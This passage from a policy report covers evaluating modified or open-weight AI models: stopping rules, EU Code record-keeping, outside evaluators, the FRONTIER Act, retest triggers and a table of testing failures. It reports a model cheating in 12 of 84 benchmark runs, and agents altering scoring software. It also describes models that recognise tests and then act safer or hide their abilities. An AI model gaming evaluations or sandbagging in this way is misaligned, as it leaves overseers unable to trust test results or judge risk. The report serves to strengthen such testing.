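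The rule for when to stop testing is the easiest part of the procedure to leave vague. Without a clear rule, a team can stop as soon as it gets a reassuring score, or spend months on an attack that no plausible adversary would have the resources to carry out. The rule should require the team to try several different methods before stopping, because ten small variations on a poor method may all fail for the same reason.

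The EU Code is a good guide to record-keeping. In its report to the AI Office, a developer must explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these exist. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and supply more on request. It must also keep detailed descriptions of the evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

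Five sample transcripts can show an outsider what a test looked like but may miss occasional problems. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 cheating violations in 84 runs, so five runs chosen at random would have at most about a 55% chance of including one. A reviewer who wants to estimate the rate of cheating needs the full set of transcripts.

Replication doesn't require publishing everything. The altered weights and the training data may be dangerous, so the developer should keep them in a secure environment and let qualified reviewers work with them there. The public version of the procedure can still give the budgets, comparison models, limits and results. CSET criticises the Code because it only requires developers to publish summaries under limited conditions.

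Outside evaluators need enough access to find mistakes that the developer missed. Under Appendix 3 of the Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, they should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity and reasoning. They also need enough computing power and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe, or if the developer searches early and can't find qualified ones. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

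The Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days isn't enough for outside evaluators to repeat an attack that took a developer's team four months. The evaluators could use the time better by starting from the team's best altered model, checking how the team chose its data and settings, and trying to improve the attack. If they quickly raise the score, the developer's team probably stopped too early.

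Reviewers also need independence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give licensed verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifiers would report to the government at least every six months and would have to describe any material limits on what they could see. The bill would also forbid developers from making payment for separate compliance audits depend on the result. Developers could adopt both rules now for reviews of their modification tests.

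### When to test again

The procedure should list the events that require a new test, most obviously a change to the model. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or mode of release.

The FRONTIER Act gives three examples of a "substantial modification": enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing model weights and adding a new feature. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria for recognising such changes. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was introduced in July and then went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

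The bill may later also cover the use of AI to build other models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is reworking the text. According to that report, her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

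A model may need a new test even when its developer hasn't changed anything. Under the EU Code, serious incidents and near misses can undermine the case for a release, and so can better evaluation methods or evidence that the original tests don't reflect real use. The developer of the invented model could add some specific events:

- someone publishes a scaffold that raises a similar model's score by more than 3 points;
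- a much stronger teacher model becomes available for distillation;
- an open-weight agent succeeds at a modification that earlier agents could not do;
- an altered version of the model appears online with a dangerous new ability;
- the developer of a comparison model withdraws its claim that the model is safe.

Retesting protects people less once the weights are public, because nobody can recall them. Hosting sites can remove dangerous copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but determined people can still find or share other copies. After a bad result, defenders can still prepare, and the developer can decide not to publish a stronger successor. For an open-weight model, testers should therefore try to anticipate the developments likely to trigger a retest, by testing the model with the strongest available scaffolds,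 teachers and agents while the developer can still withhold it.

### Common failures

Some testing errors make a model look safer than it is, while others exaggerate its ability or the amount a release would add. Testers can't assume these errors will cancel out. In the invented release, the best current open-weight model might have scored only 43 without fine-tuning or a scaffold. Comparing that with the new model's 57 would suggest the new model added 14 points, when the real difference was 2. A saturated test can instead hide a real difference, because two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on harder work.

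Models that recognise tests are especially hard to assess. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might behave more safely or show less ability during a test than it would for an attacker.

| Failure | Signs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The score is still rising at the largest computing budget; a few correct examples raise it sharply; transcripts contain refusals | Remove refusals, fine-tune briefly on correct solutions, and extend the budget |
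| Untuned comparison models | Only the new model received specialist training, tools or a strong scaffold | Give every comparison model the same attack and effort |
| Saturated proxies | Old and new models all score near the maximum; better tools no longer change the score | Use harder tasks, and do not treat the old test as evidence of safety |
| Cheating counted as skill | Scores fall sharply on unseen questions; test answers appear in the training data; the agent changed the scoring software | Read transcripts, keep final tests on a separate machine, and report clean runs separately |
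| A model that recognises the test | Its reasoning mentions an evaluation; results change when the task looks like ordinary use | Make test and real tasks harder to tell apart, compare behaviour on both, and widen the safety margin |
| Pathways judged separately | Every pathway passes, but nobody has tested a combination | Test pairs in which one pathway supplies what another lacks |
| Limits changed after the results | The final threshold or comparison model differs from the one in the original procedure | Keep dated versions, and have outside reviewers judge the results against the original |
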